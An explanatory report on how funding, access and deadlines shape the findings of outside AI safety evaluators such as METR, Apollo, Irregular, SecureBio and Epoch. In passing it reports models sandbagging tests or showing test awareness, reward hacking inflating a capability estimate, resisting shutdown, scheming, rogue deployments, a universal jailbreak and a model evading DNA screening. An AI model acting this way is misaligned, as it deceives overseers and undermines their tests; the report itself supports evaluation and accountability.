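# Commercial incentives of AI safety evaluation firms and the framing of dangerous-capability findings

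## What is a dangerous-capability evaluation, and who outside the labs runs one?

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as carry out a cyberattack or help someone build a biological weapon. The labs, meaning the companies that develop the most advanced models (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and a few others), run many of these tests themselves and give some of the work to outside organisations. These evaluators range from venture-backed companies to charities and government institutes. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Andrew Freedman, head of the nonprofit Fathom, estimates that the field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. Labs use the results when they decide whether to release a model and with which restrictions. Journalists and lawmakers use them as evidence of how dangerous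 AI has become.

Most of the testing concerns cyberattack, biology and autonomous action. For cyberattack, evaluators often set "capture the flag" challenges, in which they hide a piece of text, the flag, in a target computer system and the model passes if it finds the flag. A realistic biology trial would itself be dangerous, so evaluators use proxies. The Boston nonprofit SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety wrote one of these, the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers troubleshooting complex laboratory protocols. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, a 2025 post about the test, reports that expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions from their own sub-areas, while OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8%.

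The best-known measure of autonomous action is the "time horizon" developed by METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that studies AI agents, which are models that use tools to work through long tasks. METR estimates how long each task in a large set takes a human, fits a curve to the model's successes and failures, and uses it to find the task length at which the model is expected to succeed at a chosen rate, usually 50%.

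### Capability, propensity and safeguards

Those examples all measure capability, meaning what a model can do. A propensity evaluation measures what a model tends to do unprompted or under pressure, such as whether it deceives its user. A safeguard test measures whether the protections around a model work, such as whether an attacker can get past its refusals. Labs also distinguish capability from propensity. Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's public models in 2025, and *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) lists propensities such as sycophancy and self-preservation separately from the capability to undermine oversight.

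In a capability test, the evaluator wants the safeguards off and coaches the model towards its best performance. In a safeguard test, the safeguards stay on and the evaluator tries to get past them as an attacker would. In a propensity test, the evaluator sets up a situation and watches what the model does, without coaching, which would spoil the test.

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes a safeguard test and a propensity test of its 2026 model GPT-5.5. Experts at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) attacked the safeguards and found a "universal jailbreak", a single attack pattern that drew forbidden cyber content from the model across the malicious queries OpenAI had supplied. Apollo Research, which specialises in deceptive behaviour, tested for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. It gave the model reason to think that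 high scores might block its release or lead developers to remove some of its abilities. GPT-5.5 kept answering correctly, but in 52% of those samples Apollo saw moderate or stronger signs in the model's written reasoning that it suspected a test of its alignment, which makes the good behaviour harder to interpret.

Money and reputation probably affect each kind of test differently, though this is an inference from incentives, not evidence of anyone's conduct. A high capability score suggests that a model is more dangerous but also a better product, so a lab can accept it and may even advertise it. A finding that a model schemes against its users has no commercial upside for the lab, but it can bring the evaluator a good deal of attention. A safeguard test finds fault with something the lab has built, and some evaluators also sell fixes. Gray Swan, a security company, advertises both adversarial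 testing and live protection for AI systems in *Research-First AI Security*.

Guidance on reporting is also uneven. OpenAI's playbook covers claims about capability and safeguards, as well as comparisons between models, but a footnote leaves propensity claims for later work. Propensity claims depend most on the situation an evaluator chooses to build.

### From contract to headline

A finding is easiest to trace when it comes from a cyber test of an unreleased OpenAI model, because OpenAI has published parts of its contracts and the press has described the routine of Irregular, an Israeli company that is one of OpenAI's main cyber testers.

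An outside evaluation of an OpenAI model starts with a non-disclosure agreement and an offer of payment. OpenAI says it offers payment to every outside evaluator, though some decline. According to the excerpts in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), evaluators may use their work for non-commercial research and academic publication if they reveal no confidential information and OpenAI approves in writing beforehand. Confidential information includes anything an unreleased model produces and anything the evaluator discovers by using it.

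OpenAI gives outside evaluators early checkpoints (saved versions of a model still in development), and for cyber and biology tests it supplies versions with and without safety measures. For o3, evaluators also received the final launch candidates, according to OpenAI's answers in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025). Evaluators often have only days to run their tests.

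A careful evaluator designs the tasks before testing begins. The AI Security Institute's (AISI) *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes a form of preregistration, the scientific practice of fixing the analysis before seeing the data. AISI's staff write and review the tasks, the scoring rules and a draft report, including the headline statements they expect to make, before they access the model. This helps prevent slant because it leaves them less room to choose a framing after seeing the results. AISI runs quick automated tests first. If a result is worrying or surprising, it follows up with slower work, such as attacks by human experts or "uplift" studies, which compare people who have the model's help with people who have only existing tools such as internet search.

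The Indian Express reported in August 2026 that Irregular usually places the model in a sandbox, a sealed computer environment, and tells it to attack a target and do whatever is necessary to succeed. Sometimes the goal is impossible, and Irregular scores the techniques the model tries. At other times, it scores how effectively the model hacks the target.

The next step is elicitation, which means using prompts, tools and repeated attempts to draw out a model's best performance. It can change a result substantially. In one AISI cyber test, raising the model's token limit from 10 million to 100 million (tokens are the chunks of text a model reads and writes) improved performance by up to 59%, and OpenAI notes that performance was still climbing at the top of that range. Weak elicitation therefore understates what a determined attacker could achieve. An evaluator that tunes its prompts on the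 same tasks it later scores will overstate the capability, so AISI keeps separate tasks for tuning and testing.

Scoring a captured flag is trivial, but open-ended answers need a human expert or a second model that grades against an expert's checklist. Even a clear success may need checking. METR first estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at roughly 13 hours. Its reviewers then found that some of the successes came from reward hacking, meaning that the model had exploited a shortcut in the task or the scoring. Without those successes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours. An evaluator could have published the first, more dramatic estimate in good faith.

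The evaluator reports privately to the lab before release, and Irregular also recommends safeguards. The lab then publishes a system card, the report that accompanies a new model, often with a summary of the outside results. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it reports outside findings in these cards "where possible and relevant", so the lab decides what to include. NPR found that the cards can give little detail about the methods behind the results. Some evaluators publish fuller reports on their own websites. METR and Irregular did so for GPT-5, and Apollo did so for o1, in each case after OpenAI had reviewed the text for confidentiality and accuracy.

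Journalists work from what has been published. OpenAI noted in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* that its system card included Apollo's tests of o1 for scheming, a model's covert pursuit of goals its developers did not intend. Apollo Research's *About Apollo* lists *TIME* and *MIT Technology Review* among the outlets that covered its findings that year. By the time findings reach the press, several parties have summarized them in turn, and each could change the emphasis without changing a number.

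Some evaluators publish their findings themselves instead of through a lab's system card. One is Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies hacking by AI and whether people can keep control of advanced models. Its website mentions coverage in the *Wall Street Journal* and on Fox News, and Elon Musk's description of its results on models resisting shutdown as "concerning".

### Why labs let outsiders in

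The Frontier Model Forum, the labs' industry body, says outsiders can confirm a lab's work, test its claims by independent methods, or supply expertise and staff that the lab lacks. Few people combine skill in drawing out a model's abilities with deep knowledge of pathogens or hacking, and some of the relevant knowledge is classified, which gives government evaluators an advantage over companies. However, labs know their own models best, and they give up some control when they let outsiders test them.

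Sometimes a lab runs the evaluation itself and asks outsiders only to review it. Before releasing gpt-oss, a set of models that anyone can download and modify, OpenAI retrained them to see how dangerous a malicious user could make them. Few outsiders have the infrastructure to repeat that work, so OpenAI asked evaluators to review its methods and results. It changed its procedure in response and published its reasons for rejecting some of their recommendations.

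The second motive is credibility. A lab has an interest in declaring its own model safe, and OpenAI presents outside assessment as protection against "self-confirmation" and a way to build trust. But the AI Security Institute considered the science too young for outside tests to certify that a system is safe, so a lab that names an evaluator in a system card is reporting only that a test took place and what it found.

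The labs' own safety policies are another reason for outside testing. These policies typically set capability thresholds, such as substantial help with building a biological weapon, and commit the lab to stronger protections once a model crosses one. Outside tests can help a lab judge whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether its protections are adequate. A result close to a threshold can therefore cost the lab money by delaying or restricting the product. Labs have placed this obligation on themselves. NPR reported in September 2026 that no law requires outside evaluation; the European Union's AI Act only recommends it, and the document that six technology companies signed at the White House that month, which includes a pledge to work with an independent auditor or evaluator, is voluntary.

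### How outside testing grew

Outside testing of this kind began in earnest with GPT-4 in 2023, when OpenAI gave early access to a small team called ARC Evals, now METR. The British government began to build its own institute that November. Pre-release access seems to have remained rare until the second half of 2024, when METR and Apollo Research tested o1. That December, OpenAI's *Early access for safety testing* invited other safety researchers to apply for access to the company's next models. By 2025 the practice was routine at OpenAI. The American and British institutes, METR, Apollo and Irregular all tested o3, and outside groups tested GPT-5 on long autonomous tasks, scheming, laboratory planning and hacking. Apollo says it ran evaluations for all the major labs that year. In 2026 the debate turned to whether testing shortly before release is enough. Anthropic announced that staff of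 the consulting firm Accenture would evaluate its models from inside the company, with access similar to employees', and Apollo argued that testing only the final version of a model could not have caught recent incidents that arose earlier in development.

### The main evaluators

Apollo began in 2023 under a nonprofit sponsor. In January, Apollo Research (2026) announced its change to a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public purpose written into its charter. It made the change because it expected demand that it could hardly meet as a nonprofit. Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, changed only its name, and its *Introducing Frontier AI Security* describes it as a venture-funded security company. METR's *Privacy Notice* lists it as a 501(c)(3), the American tax category for charities. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is a government body within the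 National Institute of Standards and Technology. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports on a contest in attacking AI agents, which CAISI studied with Gray Swan, AISI and several labs.

| Evaluator | Legal form | Speciality |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Nonprofit, 501(c)(3) | Autonomous agents, loss of control |
| Apollo Research | Public benefit corporation | Scheming and deception |
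| Irregular (formerly Pattern Labs) | Private company | Cyberattack and defence |
| SecureBio | Nonprofit | Biology |
| Palisade Research | Nonprofit, 501(c)(3) | Cyberattack, human control of models |
| Gray Swan | Private company | Attacks on safeguards and agents |
| FAR.AI | Nonprofit | AI security research and testing |
| Transluce | Nonprofit | Research on model behaviour |
| Andon Labs | Private company (unconfirmed) | Long-running autonomous agents |
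| AI Security Institute (AISI) | UK government body | Misuse, autonomy, safeguards |
| CAISI | Centre within a US government agency | Security of models and agents |

Five of these eleven are nonprofits and two belong to governments, so the usual term "evaluation firms" fits at most four of them, and commercial incentives in the strict sense are only part of the subject. An organization's legal form also doesn't show where its money comes from. FAR.AI, whose website is titled *FAR.AI is an AI security research and adoption non-profit*, offers labs pre-deployment testing and consulting. SecureBio (2026) reports contracts with CAISI and, as part of a group that FAR.AI leads, with the European Commission. METR refuses payment from labs but uses large amounts of computing that they provide free.

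## Who pays the evaluators, and what does the money reward?

### Fees from labs

Apollo Research charges labs for its evaluations. Its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) lists the rules for this paid work. Apollo generally asks for fair market value, which is roughly the price two unconnected parties would agree on. It refuses work if the payment depends on the outcome, and it takes no separate grants or investments from organisations whose models it evaluates or expects to evaluate. Anyone at Apollo with a financial interest in a lab stays out of that lab's evaluation. Apollo also turns down work that would misrepresent its results.

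According to its published principles, SecureBio asks some companies to cover the costs of an assessment, takes no money from others, and discloses in every public report whether it received money. OpenAI, for example, covered the costs of SecureBio's GPT-5.5 evaluation. SecureBio also refuses any funding that depends on results.

The ban on outcome-dependent pay prevents the most direct form of influence, a bonus for a reassuring result, but it doesn't remove the incentive to win the next contract. An evaluator whose report delays a product still gets its fee, but it may wonder whether the lab will hire it again, even if nobody at the lab makes a threat. Fees therefore reward whatever makes a lab likely to return, including speed, discretion and technical skill as well as findings the lab can accept. They can also reward finding problems, because a lab that wants to discover them before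 its users do has little reason to keep paying a tester that never finds any.

This incentive is stronger when more of an evaluator's income comes from one lab and when the lab could easily replace the evaluator. "Fair market value" is also a looser standard here than in most trades, because a market with a few dozen sellers and a handful of large buyers gives little basis for judging a price.

### Venture capital

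Irregular has investors to satisfy as well as clients. In September 2025 it announced that it had raised $80 million in a round led by Sequoia Capital and Redpoint Ventures. Wilson Sonsini (2025), the law firm that advised Irregular, describes the money as seed and Series A funding, the first two stages of venture investment. Brandom (2025) reported in TechCrunch that the deal valued the company at $450 million, citing a single source close to the deal. Irregular (2025) said only that its annual revenue was in the "millions". If that meant less than $10 million, investors valued the company at more than 45 times its annual revenue.

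A price like that makes sense only if revenue multiplies. Venture funds expect many of their companies to return little and rely on a few that grow enormously, and they usually take their profit when a company is sold or lists its shares. A firm of roughly 45 people that tests models for half a dozen labs could be a sound business and still disappoint its investors. Irregular therefore needs labs to return with each new model, along with other customers and products. CTech's *Secret AI startup Irregular surfaces with $80M to test artificial intelligence limits* mentions government clients alongside OpenAI and Anthropic. SiliconANGLE's *Irregular raises $80M to set AI security standards for frontier models* (2025) reports that the new money was for defensive systems and security tools as well as testing infrastructure.

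Irregular's funding announcement gives an idea of what helps to sell such a company. The firm pointed out that OpenAI's system cards cite its evaluations, and that Anthropic and the British government use SOLVE, its framework for scoring cyber risk. A mention in a system card is therefore also a commercial asset that only the lab can grant. In the same announcement, Shaun Maguire, a partner at Sequoia, said that "the real AI security threats haven't emerged yet". He may well be right, but he has also invested on that assumption, and the investment pays off only if customers come to share it.

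Venture capital rewards evidence of a serious and growing threat, as long as it does not make the labs that supply the work look reckless. Irregular may be freer to report findings that do so than this suggests. Its chief executive, Dan Lahav, said in August 2026 that it was still working with AI companies, even though its own mistake had let several clients' models hack outside organisations during tests. If labs kept Irregular on after that, they probably cannot easily replace a specialist cyber tester.

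Apollo Research took on investors of its own when it became a public benefit corporation. It named the venture firm 50Y as the leader of its seed round, with Juniper Ventures, Macroscopic Ventures and the entrepreneur Bryan Johnson among the other investors. To protect its mission, Apollo reserved one of its three board seats for a "mission director" who is independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission first. It will add a second such seat if the board grows to six. The first mission director is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher known for his warnings about rapid AI progress. He can object to a decision, but he has no veto, so the other two directors can outvote him. Given his views, he is also a better safeguard against pressure to make findings sound reassuring than against pressure to make them sound alarming.

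### Donations

METR relies on donations rather than clients or shareholders. The donors it lists include the Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED), Schmidt Sciences, The Pew Charitable Trusts, the UK's AI Security Institute and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. METR accepts no money from AI companies and no donations made or directed by employees of frontier labs. It was previously open to gifts from lab employees other than senior decision-makers, as long as such gifts made up less than half of its funding.

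METR accepts what it calls "significant free tokens", meaning free use of the labs' models for its evaluations, research and engineering. METR cannot pay salaries with these tokens, but if a lab withdrew them, it would have to find money to replace them or run fewer experiments.

Evaluators also have to persuade donors that their work matters. METR's *Why donate?* presents three projects. In one, METR found that the length of tasks AI agents can complete had doubled about every seven months for six years. Another is the Frontier Risk Report, a pilot assessment for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave access. The third is a randomised trial in which experienced open-source developers overestimated how much AI tools helped them. That trial makes AI look less impressive, so METR isn't showing donors only frightening results.

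METR's *Progress Report* (2026), an update for supporters covering March to June, shows the fundraising pressure more clearly. METR claims that no earlier independent assessment of catastrophic AI risk was as rigorous as its Frontier Risk Report, describes its access as unprecedented and highlights a profile in the *New York Times*. It tells supporters that agents inside the labs plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment" (a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission), but that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it running against a serious effort to shut it down. METR expected sturdier rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months, but it knew of no agent that, outside artificial scenarios, had taken egregious steps to gain long-term power.

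The superlatives in that update describe METR's own rigour and access, while its claims about danger are qualified. One would expect this if donors reward importance and trustworthiness more than fright, though a single update is thin evidence. METR still has a financial interest in people believing that advanced AI is risky, because fewer would donate if they came to think the risk was small. It also competes with the labs for researchers, whose pay is rising rapidly, and has said that fundraising limits its hiring to some degree.

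A donor can also become as important as a dominant client. Epoch AI is a nonprofit that measures AI progress and tests models, sometimes for labs. Its *Funders* page lists gifts of at least $70,000, almost all with their amounts. The grantmaker Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, accounts for about $47.8 million between June 2022 and October 2026, more than 95% of the listed total. Epoch could not easily replace Coefficient Giving, which sells no models for Epoch to rate favorably but does have views about which questions deserve money.

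### Government contracts and grants

Governments also pay evaluators. SecureBio works for the European Commission under a tender called "Technical Assistance for AI Safety". Its contract falls under the first lot, which covers how AI might widen access to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. SecureBio describes this as its second major government contract for biological threat evaluations, after the one from CAISI. METR earns a small part of its income from a contract to advise the European AI Office on methods for assessing loss-of-control risks.

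A contractor in this position doesn't need to please a lab, and its pay doesn't depend on how any particular model scores. But the buyer chooses which threat to evaluate before the work begins. A team hired to monitor biological risk is more likely to win a renewal if officials still think the risk needs monitoring when the contract ends, and laws requiring model evaluations can make this demand last longer. AISI and CAISI face a similar problem because they depend on public budgets and have to convince politicians that the danger justifies the expense.

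Government work can also be less public. Epoch prefers projects with public results but makes exceptions when it advises governments on sensitive topics. A government contractor may therefore publish less than an evaluator paid by a lab.

### Lab money by another route

In 2026 the OpenAI Foundation gave SecureBio $17.2 million. The Foundation is a nonprofit whose endowment is a stake of roughly a quarter in OpenAI's for-profit company, and their boards are almost identical. The grant funds SecureBio's Detection division, which sequences genetic material from wastewater and nasal swabs to catch outbreaks early, especially engineered ones. SecureBio's AI division tests OpenAI's models.

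One of the SecureBio staff who worked on the grant publicly asked whether the AI division might hold back criticism of OpenAI to improve the Detection division's chances of more money. The grant gives neither OpenAI nor the Foundation formal control over what SecureBio publishes about models, and the divisions have separate leadership and budgets. The same person argued that the best evidence against the concern came from April 2026, when the AI division was evaluating GPT-5.5 and the Foundation had not yet decided on the grant. The AI division's leaders knew about the application but still published a serious criticism: on several benchmarks, the model appeared to deflect a dangerous question, then answered a related one whose solution carried over easily to the first.

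Publishing that with millions of dollars pending counts for more than any written policy. But it is a single case, reported by someone whose division received the money, and no outsider can compare the published wording with what the AI division would have written without the grant. The staff member worried less about open pressure than about evaluators slowly becoming more generous without being asked. They also worried that an evaluator might become unfairly harsh to prove its independence. On this account, an ordinary evaluation fee is a closer financial tie than the grant, because no internal wall separates the evaluators from the fee.

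Apollo's ban on side grants would rule out a comparable gift from OpenAI. Whether it would rule out one from the OpenAI Foundation depends on whether Apollo treats the two as the same organisation. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists Apollo among 11 recipients that shared more than $5 million from a pooled fund. Apollo's project was to build monitors that detect scheming without looking inside the model. The Forum, which is the labs' industry body, launched the fund in 2023, chiefly to support new model evaluations. Its *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund* puts the initial sum at over $10 million, with the Packard Foundation and the investor Jaan Tallinn among the donors. A shared fund makes it harder for any one lab to punish a critic, but it also makes it harder for a reader to tell whose money supported the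 work.

### Selling protection against the danger

Some evaluators also sell defences against the dangers they measure, so an alarming finding can help them sell those defences. Examples are Gray Swan and Irregular, which tests models for cyberattack capabilities.

Apollo joined them with Watcher, a product that monitors coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run code with little supervision. Apollo Research's *AI Agent Monitoring* advertises it as a way to catch dangerous behaviour before it becomes an incident. A recruitment post, *Apollo Research is hiring across Watcher product engineering*, lists "deception, overclaiming, oversight subversion or scope overreach" among the failures it addresses. Apollo also looks for deception and oversight subversion when it evaluates a lab's model. When a system card cites Apollo's finding that a new model sometimes deceives its users, it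 gives companies a reason to buy a monitor and names a firm that sells one.

A second complication is that labs build monitors too. In 2026 Apollo ran trial attacks on Anthropic's auto mode, which decides whether a coding agent may take its next action, and on OpenAI's Codex auto-review. If Apollo finds these monitors weak, its own monitor, Watcher, looks more useful. But Apollo also has a reason to be tactful if it wants more work from Anthropic and OpenAI. No one outside Apollo can tell whether these opposing interests cancel out.

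There are practical reasons to combine the two businesses. People who have spent months finding ways around a monitor know what a better one needs, and a lab that learns of a weakness wants help fixing it. After its trial with OpenAI, Apollo began working with the company on the vulnerabilities found in the trial. Apollo keeps its product team separate from its research. Exaggerating a finding to a lab is also risky, because the lab can rerun the test on its own model. An ordinary company that buys monitoring for its coding agents usually can't rerun the tests, so the conflict of interest matters most with these customers.

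Nonprofit evaluators have much the same financial incentive as for-profit ones. SecureBio's talks with OpenAI began because someone at OpenAI was thinking about how to prepare for models that could help attackers cause a pandemic. Evidence that models are acquiring that ability strengthens the case for paying SecureBio's Detection division, and SecureBio's AI division produces some of that evidence.

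The product an evaluator sells can also be a kind of evaluation. In September 2026 Apollo Research argued that meaningful outside testing requires "embedded" evaluators, who work inside the labs as Accenture's staff are to do at Anthropic. The following month Apollo said its own work on monitors was shifting towards embedded evaluations. The argument may be correct, but Apollo stands to gain if labs accept it.

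### The FrontierMath affair

The best-known failure to disclose a lab's funding involves FrontierMath, a set of several hundred very hard problems, nearly all unpublished, that Epoch created to measure how well models do advanced mathematics. A lab paid for the test by which the public would judge its model. FrontierMath doesn't test for dangerous capabilities, but the same conflict of interest could arise with any capability test.

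Epoch announced the benchmark in November 2024 without mentioning OpenAI. On 20 December OpenAI presented its o3 model with a score of just over 25%. By Epoch's account, models such as GPT-4 and Gemini scored below 2% at the time. The same day, Epoch revised its paper to thank OpenAI for its support. In January, as Fortune (2025) reported, an Epoch contractor complained on the online forum LessWrong that mathematicians who had contributed problems did not know about OpenAI's support. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologised and said that the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing it earlier.

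Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* reports that OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 problems and had access to the solutions for all but a holdout set of 50. Epoch was free to test any model on the problems and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's permission to reveal the company's involvement. It asked before the November announcement and received permission only ahead of the o3 launch. The contract did not stop Epoch from telling contributors that an AI company was paying, and Epoch conceded that it should have told them more systematically.

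In the apology, Besiroglu described the holdout set as unseen by OpenAI. Epoch corrected this in a fuller account, explaining that the set was not yet finished and that OpenAI would receive its questions but not the solutions.

None of this shows that o3's score was wrong. Epoch said it had an oral agreement that OpenAI would not train on the problems, and an OpenAI researcher said the company had not used them to guide o3's development. But a lab can benefit from a private test without training on it, by repeatedly testing early versions of a model and keeping the changes that raise the score. Readers who assumed that no lab had the problems probably gave the 25% score more weight than they otherwise would have. OpenAI also decided when the public could learn who had paid, and it chose to allow this when o3 had a good result.

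Epoch promised to disclose future industry sponsorship and data access from the outset, and its public pages now do much of this. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* states that OpenAI supports the project. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* adds that OpenAI has exclusive access to a subset of the benchmark and refers readers to a conflict-of-interest statement. Epoch's list of funders also names its engagements with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic.

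Disclosure of the arrangement changed more than the arrangement itself. OpenAI kept its exclusive access and continued to work with Epoch, including on a 2026 audit of the FrontierMath data. In June 2026, Epoch released a new version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. A lab has good reasons to want a sound test, but it also benefits when corrections show that answers its model gave were wrongly marked as incorrect.

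### Should evaluators take the labs' money?

Apollo and METR disagree about how evaluators should be paid. Apollo argues that evaluators deserve fair compensation and that the field should model itself on larger, established industries. Financial auditing is an obvious comparison, since audited companies also pay their auditors. Apollo presents fees as a temporary arrangement until the field is mature enough for other mechanisms.

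Epoch aims to charge at least as much as industry consultants would, so that it does not subsidise its partners. This suggests another reason for evaluators to charge. When they work for free, donors pay for a service that some of the richest companies in the world could easily afford.

METR says that independent funding lets it choose the most promising research and helps keep that research accurate. This independence matters more because METR reviews the labs' own arguments that their models are safe, and readers deciding whether to trust such a review will reasonably ask who paid for it. METR says of its risk assessments that it "does not accept compensation for this work".

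The dispute is largely about how much fees add to an evaluator's existing dependence on labs. METR already relies on them for models, confidential information and free tokens, so refusing fees removes only one source of dependence. If labs influence evaluators mainly through access, METR gives up a good deal of income for a modest gain in independence. The gain is large if their influence comes mainly from the prospect of the next contract. The SecureBio staff member's view that fees constrain evaluators more than the Foundation's grant does is a point in METR's favour, since it comes from someone inside an organisation that accepts both.

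METR's donation-funded model is the better choice for the most consequential judgments, such as whether a lab's safety argument holds up. It seems less likely to work for routine tests of every major release, which would require far more donated money. Epoch's accounts show how heavily even a well-known nonprofit can depend on one donor. Fees like those Apollo and SecureBio describe are probably unavoidable for routine work, and they would be easier to trust if readers knew how large they were.

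### What remains undisclosed

Readers mostly do not know who pays the evaluators or what the money rewards. Irregular has described its revenue only as "millions" and has not said how much comes from each lab. Apollo named its investors but not how much it raised from them, and its conflict-of-interest policy does not list prices or limit the share of revenue that may come from one client. Either company could get most of its income from a single lab without outsiders knowing.

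The nonprofits disclose more, but they also leave out what their dealings with labs are worth. Epoch gives amounts for nearly all its large donors but none for its work with labs, and it may leave out engagements worth less than $30,000. METR puts no dollar value on its free tokens. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) includes funding and lab relationships among the kinds of information that METR sorts into six levels, from public to "internally siloed". METR may therefore keep some details of its funding confidential. That doesn't mean it has secret backers, and a donor may have ordinary reasons for privacy.

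Contract terms are even harder to find. OpenAI has published excerpts from its agreements with evaluators, but the excerpts do not show what any evaluator earned or whether it could expect further work. Part of the FrontierMath contract became public only because a contractor complained, and its most important clause kept the funder's name secret.

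## What power do labs have over evaluators besides payment?

METR takes no money from the labs, but it can test an unreleased model only if a lab lets it. The lab also decides how many days the test may last, which version of the model METR sees and which confidential facts METR may publish. An evaluator that hopes to test the next model has reason to stay on good terms with the lab, whether or not the lab pays it. METR acknowledged this in a disclosure that NPR quoted, writing that its work with unreleased models and its free use of the labs' products "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies".

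### Who is invited

The Frontier Model Forum (2025) says its member labs use outside assessments "where appropriate". The labs decide when an assessment is appropriate and who conducts it. Anthropic chose Accenture to supply its embedded evaluators, although Accenture already had a deal with another part of Anthropic to promote Anthropic's AI tools to businesses. According to NPR, neither company's press release addressed the potential conflict. A firm that promotes a product has an interest in that product looking safe, though Accenture may still do the job well.

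Outsiders may never learn that a lab has turned an evaluator away. At METR, only the researchers directly involved in a test know which lab supplied an unreleased model, and they call it by a codename such as "playful-panda". METR warns its staff against confirming that they lack access to something, because this reveals information by elimination. Such rules protect trade secrets, and labs would probably share less without them. But they make it hard for METR's staff to mention that a lab has refused or withdrawn access.

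Under METR's confidentiality policy, staff may discuss labs only on the basis of public information and should avoid blanket statements except in official communications. One example of a statement to avoid is that no lab is close to being able to do a certain task. That statement would be reassuring, so the rule keeps some of the best-informed outsiders from reassuring the public as well as from alarming it.

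### How much time evaluators get

OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days with GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model it released in September 2026, but SecureBio received four, spread over six calendar days. SecureBio disclosed this under AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's voluntary standard, which notes that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. SecureBio also reduced the scope of its assessment, but NPR's report on the disclosure does not name the dropped tests.

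SecureBio's work on an earlier model shows roughly what an evaluator can do in an access period of about this length. SecureBio had access to GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026, two calendar days longer than it had with Astra. It ran four tests of biological knowledge, a test of refusals and two sets of multi-step computer tasks (SecureBio, 2026). Three of its biologists also spent about 22 hours talking with the model. SecureBio did not systematically try to jailbreak the model, so it could not say whether the safeguards would stop a highly motivated user.

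Government evaluators also run short of time. Britain's AISI studied how well a monitor could catch misbehaviour by Astra, partly by reading the model's written reasoning. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), AISI ran four tests but could not complete the ones in which Astra acts as an agent, which left AISI less certain how Astra might get around a monitor in practice.

Labs often give outside evaluators little time to test a model. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators had about a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and a week or less with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Dave Kasten, head of policy at Palisade Research, told NPR that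 evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release, and that he expects the problem to get worse.

With three weeks or less to test a model, evaluators can find obvious weaknesses using tools they already have. Charnock and colleagues argue that they usually cannot design new tests, build the software a model needs to perform at its best or repeat tests that failed. A rushed evaluator may therefore miss a dangerous ability. It may also overstate one, because checking a surprising success takes time, as METR found when reward hacking doubled its first estimate for GPT-5.4. Missing an ability is probably more common, since it usually takes work to get a model's best performance. If so, short testing periods make models look safer than they are, even when everyone involved is honest.

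Labs have reasons to keep tests short. Longer tests take up staff time and can delay a release, and a model may change so much over 20 business days that the evaluator tests a version the lab never releases. A lab could reduce this last problem by letting evaluators do the slow work on early checkpoints, which OpenAI already shares, and then giving them a few days with the final version.

An evaluator can refuse to work under such conditions, but refusing gives it little leverage if the lab is willing to release the model anyway. Daniel Kokotajlo told NPR that the labs "have all the bargaining power" and can almost dictate terms. He sits on Apollo Research's board, so he has an interest in the matter, but SecureBio's experience with Astra supports his claim. OpenAI set a window a quarter as long as the standard suggests and then did not provide all of it.

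### Which version they test

The version of a model that a lab supplies can determine what an evaluator finds. For SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), OpenAI provided both the version it expected to release and a "railfree" version, which had not learned to refuse dangerous requests. One task was to design genetic sequences that get past the screening systems of companies that sell synthetic DNA. The release version refused, while the railfree version set a new record on SecureBio's test and usually evaded one commercial screening algorithm. The method it used was already known and would be inconvenient for an attacker. If OpenAI had supplied only the release version, SecureBio would have recorded a refusal and learned nothing about the model's ability to do the task.

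The version of GPT-5.5 that OpenAI gave SecureBio to test limited what the evaluation could show. OpenAI had switched off its external content filters, but on most of the protein-design tasks the model itself still refused so often that SecureBio could conclude little from the remaining answers. In SecureBio's refusal test, GPT-5.5 refused fewer harmful requests than GPT-5.4. But SecureBio had tested GPT-5.4 with filters on and GPT-5.5 with them off, so it could not say how well GPT-5.5 would refuse such requests after release.

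Evaluators also have to trust some of what labs tell them. SecureBio reported results for a version of GPT-5.6 Sol that "was stated to be" representative of the launch candidate. In an earlier evaluation, OpenAI assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's own. Charnock and colleagues see some value in such assurances but argue that fuller disclosure, up to complete internal reports and transcripts, would let evaluators check a lab's results for themselves.

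Charnock and colleagues distinguish "black-box" access, in which an evaluator can only send prompts and read the answers, from "white-box" access, in which it can inspect the model's internal calculations and retrain it. White-box access can reveal abilities that prompting misses. But it also makes the model easier to steal or copy, and an evaluator that works for several labs might unintentionally carry one lab's knowledge to another. The researchers think technical controls, contracts and on-site testing could manage most of this risk, but at present the lab decides whether those safeguards are good enough.

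### Who controls the wording

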